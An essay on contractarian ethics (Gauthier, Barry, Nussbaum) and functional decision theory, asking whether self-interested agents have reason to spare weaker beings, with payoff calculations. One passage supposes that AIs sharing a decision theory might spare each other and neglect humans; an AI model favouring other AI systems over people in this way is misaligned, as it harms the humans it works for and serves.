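In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to derive morality from self-interest. He explained in a lecture that John Rawls had used rational choice as a tool for building a theory of justice, whereas he developed moral theory as part of the theory of rational choice. Gauthier's agents may be indifferent to each other. If two such agents each maximise their own payoff in a prisoner's dilemma, both do worse than if they had cooperated. Gauthier recommends that they become constrained maximisers, who keep to a fair and mutually beneficial plan with anyone they expect to do the same, and otherwise pursue their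 own interests.

Constraint pays because others can partly see an agent's disposition. Suppose a share *r* of the population are constrained maximisers, who recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*. The rest are unconstrained, and manage to exploit a constrained maximiser with probability *q*. All other meetings end in mutual defection. With the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0:

- a constrained maximiser expects 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*;
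- an unconstrained one expects 1 + 2*rq*.

If half the population is constrained, constraint is the better disposition when *p* is more than three times *q*. Gauthier's own calculation has the same form. It also shows that agents who can't see through a skilled deceiver are at risk, because the deceiver has no reason for constraint when dealing with them, like the car salesman with ignorant buyers.

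MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* summarises the argument in two steps. It is rational to acquire the disposition because it brings the highest utility one can practically get from dealing with similar agents, and once one has it, it is rational to act on it. Critics have attacked the inference from the first step to the second. In one critic's example, an eccentric pays you $10 million to press a button that will dispose you, for the next four hours, to tear out a handful of your hair whenever someone shouts "Eureka!" You press it, and within that time your roommate shouts the word. Pressing the button was rational, but the critic doubts that tearing out your hair is.

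FDT doesn't rely on that move. The eccentric paid the agent for pressing the button, whatever it did afterwards, so an FDT agent doesn't tear out its hair. It would if the eccentric had paid only because he predicted that it would. It pays Parfit's driver for the same reason, since the driver gives a ride only if he predicts that he will be paid.

The same critic notes that constrained maximisation, as Gauthier defines it, requires cooperating even with unconditional cooperators, whereas FDT normally recommends exploiting them. Gauthier's definition protects them more than his reasons for it justify, because an agent that exploits only unconditional cooperators will lose no partners except third parties who punish this.

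### Outside the agreement

Gauthier's agents keep the terms they would have reached in a rational bargain. Each compares what it concedes with the most it could gain from cooperating, and the fair bargain makes the largest of these relative concessions as small as possible. If a weaker agent adds nothing to what the stronger one can get alone, they have no gain to bargain over. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, Gauthier replaced this rule in 2013 with one that maximises the smallest proportional gain from cooperation. The new rule doesn't help an agent with nothing to contribute either. In his book, Gauthier accepted that his theory leaves such agents out, placing animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality".

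Self-interested protection leaves out weaker agents when the others would not gain by including them. Eggers points out in *Applied ethics A challenge to contractarianism* that the contractarian agreement is purely hypothetical, so an inability to consent doesn't by itself exclude anyone.

Even an agent with something to offer may not be safe. Suppose Big and Little can each create one happy day for themselves or give two to the other. Big can also create three happy days for himself by burning Little alive. Big gets two happy days by cooperating and three by burning Little, so if Big is an egoist, he burns Little. Gauthier forbids bettering oneself by making others worse off, but the critic who devised this case reads that rule as binding only on agents who mean to cooperate, and Little isn't useful enough for Big to want to cooperate with him.

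Brian Barry, a political philosopher, called this kind of theory "justice as mutual advantage" in *Theories of Justice* (1989). He objected that its terms depend on the balance of power, so that the people who most need justice get the least from it. He had earlier raised the same problem about future generations, who can neither help nor harm us. Martha Nussbaum argued in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that the contract tradition confuses who designs a society's principles with whom the principles are for. Animals and people with severe mental disabilities may be unable to help design the principles and still be among those the principles should serve.

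Barry and Nussbaum criticise an account of justice, whereas FDT is only an account of how to get what one wants. A defender of FDT could therefore agree with everything they say about justice and still ask which weaker agents self-interest gives us reason to protect.

Gauthier's sympathisers have tried to extend his theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Lawrence Becker's proposal for insurance that guarantees decent care to anyone who needs it. This appeals to people who may become disabled, but less so if they must also cover people who are already disabled. Suppose care costs 100 units a person, and 90 healthy people each have a 10 per cent chance of needing it. They can insure each other for 10 units apiece. If 10 people who already need care join at an equal premium, everyone pays 19. The healthy therefore have a selfish reason to exclude them, unless everyone must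 decide before learning their own condition.

Another approach relies on people who already care about the weaker agent. In an example based on Andrew Cohen's work, Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she also grants moral standing to his dog, Rosko. Bob acts as a third-party enforcer, and Jane will spare Rosko if Bob's cooperation is worth more to her than what she would gain by harming the dog. In *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, Cohen (2016) argues that contractarian theories are more inclusive than Gauthier sometimes suggested, and can require decent treatment for many animals. But this protection depends on what people like Bob happen to want, so it leaves out a stray dog that nobody cares about.

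### What FDT adds

FDT can protect an agent that has nothing to offer, because the benefit of sparing it can come from another agent. Suppose Big thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that he will meet a stronger agent that treats him as he treats Little, and that he would lose 5 happy days if that agent burned him. Sparing Little therefore gains him an expected 1.5 days, while burning Little gives him 3. If Little can give him 2 days, Big forgoes only 1 day by sparing him, so he spares him. If Little can give him nothing, Big can create only 1 day for himself, so he would forgo 2 days by sparing Little, and he burns him. At a 50 per cent chance, the expected gain from sparing Little is 2.5 days, and Big spares him in both cases.

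Gauthier requires agents to be useful before they can join the agreement. FDT extends protection to agents who aren't useful, because usefulness only reduces what Big gives up by sparing an agent. This extension depends entirely on the chain argument. Big could also try to get the same benefit while giving up less, by sparing only some of the weak.

### Protecting only agents above a certain level

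An agent might spare only weaker agents above some level of ability. The proponent of an alliance to protect the weak warned that a stronger agent could then set the level higher. To see when this warning holds, suppose an agent has power over two weaker agents, one that can reason about such rules and one that can't, and a stronger agent follows the same rule as the first agent. The first agent gets 2 for each weaker agent it spares, 3 for each it exploits, and 2 more if the stronger agent spares it.

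| Rule that all the reasoners follow | From the weaker reasoner | From the non-reasoner | From the stronger agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spare everyone** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| **Spare only reasoners** | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| **Spare only agents as strong as oneself** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

The proponent is right about the bottom row. An agent that sets the level at its own strength is following a rule under which the stronger agent does the same, and so exploits it. But a level set at the ability to reason protects any agent capable of adopting that rule, however strong its neighbours are, and the agent scores one point more than it would by sparing everyone.

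Oesterheld gives essentially this argument. He calls agents superrational if they take account of how their decisions correlate with others'. He says superrational agents can exclude everyone who doesn't reason this way, because each superrational agent knows that the exclusion will never apply to it. He thinks any stricter limit is risky, since agents that look for ways to benefit by excluding other superrational agents should expect others to do the same.

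Peter Carruthers draws a similar line in moral philosophy. The lecture notes *Contractualism on animals (1)* start from the idea that a contract among rational agents will give moral standing only to rational agents. In *Contractualism and Animals*, Carruthers assumes for simplicity that no animal is a rational agent. Rawls's contractors don't know how intelligent they are, but they know they can reason, so none of them needs to worry about turning out to be an animal. Carruthers nevertheless gives moral standing to infants and severely disabled people, partly because any line drawn between humans would be open to abuse. He thinks the line between humans and animals is clear enough to avoid that danger.

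Oesterheld concedes that correlation comes in degrees, so exclusion does too. Two AIs built on the same decision theory may correlate far more closely with each other than either does with a human. In his two-player example, helping more closely correlated agents is more valuable, but he says more research is needed to find out whether this holds in larger networks. If it does, AIs might spare each other and neglect even people who fully understood the rule.

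An agent might therefore doubt that a stronger one would count it as a reasoner. Let *z* be the chance that it wouldn't. Sparing only reasoners is then worth 7 − 2*z*, and sparing everyone is still worth 6, so sparing everyone is better when *z* is above one half. If the agent would lose a hundred times as much as a victim as it gains by exploiting a non-reasoner, *z* need only exceed 1 per cent. But this again assumes that the stronger agent's treatment of supposed non-reasoners varies with how the agent itself treats them. A stronger agent could also notice that humans can discuss the rule and chickens can't, and treat the two differently.

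### Animals and agents that will never be strong

One proponent of the alliance wants it to protect all agents, "buffaloes and mosquitoes included", and to increase the number and variety of options open to them. But buffaloes can't follow the alliance's rule, so a human can exclude them without adopting a rule that also excludes humans. A selfish human would have reason to spare them only if *z* were high enough, or if someone like Bob made his good treatment of humans depend on it. Karma tests might not provide such a reason, since the testers might not care about buffaloes.

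Other agents can reason but will never have anyone in their power. The last person in Oesterheld's donation ladder is in this position, because that person's choice doesn't affect the others. A stronger agent might adopt a rule of sparing only those who have someone weaker in their power. Like the rule about reasoning, this rule never excludes the agent applying it, because that agent already has someone in its power.

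This line is less stable, however. Suppose A, B and C are the three weakest civilisations in the chain, from weakest to strongest. If the rule excludes A, B exploits A and C still spares B, so B gets 3 + 2 = 5 points instead of 4. But A was excluded because it had nobody it was required to spare, and now B doesn't either. C can exclude B for the same reason, and the civilisation above C can then exclude C. A line based on the ability to reason doesn't have this problem, because whether an agent can follow a rule doesn't depend on whom the rule protects.

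Uncertainty about rank can also protect A. An updateless agent that once thought itself equally likely to be A or B would prefer to include A, because if A were excluded, it would lose 2 points as A and gain only 1 as B. The same argument doesn't protect a chicken, since no agent choosing a policy could have turned out to be one. Only an agent so updateless that it ignored which being it was would consider the possibility of being a chicken.

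### Care for the weak and cooperation with equals

Ngo distinguishes care from cooperation, two attitudes that people often treat as rivals. Care means promoting another agent's welfare as the carer understands it. Cooperation means respecting the other agent's ability to pursue its own goals, for example by being honest and fair. He thinks care makes most sense towards agents much less capable than oneself, such as animals, infants and future people, while cooperation makes most sense towards agents of roughly equal ability.

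He finds that FDT makes it much easier to derive many cooperative principles from self-interest. He is more cautious about deriving care this way. He sees updatelessness as an interesting hint that it might be possible, but he doesn't know what it would mean to make commitments before having any values.

Ngo's distinction matters because a cooperative policy may protect very weak agents poorly. A strong agent can respect a rival's goals by asking what they are and staying out of its territory. An infant or a cow may not have goals that anyone could bargain over, and a strong agent might even be able to choose what it wants. Ngo points out that if we simply maximised the agency of future beings, we would make them want only things that are very easy to get. A protector that earned its good treatment by satisfying the weak could likewise give them desires that are easy to satisfy. Ngo himself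 cares about the welfare of all present and future agents for its own sake, and uses cooperation as a means.

A policy based on cooperation can also protect things that a caring person would ignore. Oesterheld imagines Luca, who cares only about conscious experience and believes that the inhabitants of certain other universes aren't conscious but reason about decisions much as he does. Oesterheld thinks Luca still has reason to promote these beings' values if he can do so with little sacrifice, because others who reason as he does are then more likely to promote his. A chicken can suffer, but its decisions don't correlate with Luca's in the relevant way, so cooperation gives him no such reason to protect it.

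### Promoting what other agents value

Oesterheld's larger argument gives another reason to protect the chicken. He supposes that a very large universe contains many agents who reason alike but want different things and will never meet. He recommends that they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions. For example, someone who cares only about reducing suffering might have to choose between reducing it by 1 unit and doing 100 units of good for agents with other values. If those agents face similar choices, everyone does better when they all choose the larger gains for others. An FDT agent would accept this argument only to the extent that the agents' choices depend on each other subjunctively.

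Suppose 100 such agents have equal weight in the sum, and one of them has power over a species of helpless animals. It would gain 1 unit by exploiting them. If 20 of the other agents each value the animals' safety at 0.1 units, sparing the animals is worth 2 units in total, so the agent should spare them in return for the concessions that others make to its own values elsewhere. If only 5 of the others care that much, sparing the animals is worth 0.5 units, and the agent should exploit them.

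The animals' own interests don't appear in the sum, and some agents may want them to suffer. If 10 agents value the animals' suffering as much as the 20 value their safety, the net benefit of sparing them falls to 1 unit, which is no more than the agent gives up. Oesterheld illustrates this with a donation game for 20 sadists in which the prize is time torturing a slave. If their decisions correlate, they do best by cooperating, which increases the total amount of torture.

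The agent also has to want something that distant agents can provide. Oesterheld excludes anyone who cares only about their own mental states or their own part of the universe. A paperclip-maximiser that values paperclips everywhere could join, but an agent that cares only about its own survival has nothing to gain from distant agents.

Whether the arrangement protects many weak beings depends on how many of its members value them even when they are far away. Oesterheld thinks studying how values evolve can give us at least weak evidence about this. Human behaviour is only partly encouraging. He observes that most people in rich countries would rescue a child drowning in a nearby pond, but they give comparatively little to charity and usually prefer local causes even when their money would do more good abroad. Many people do object to murder and lying wherever they happen, not only to committing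 them themselves. If enough agents elsewhere object to exploiting the helpless in the same way, a strong agent that doesn't object could still have a reason to refrain.
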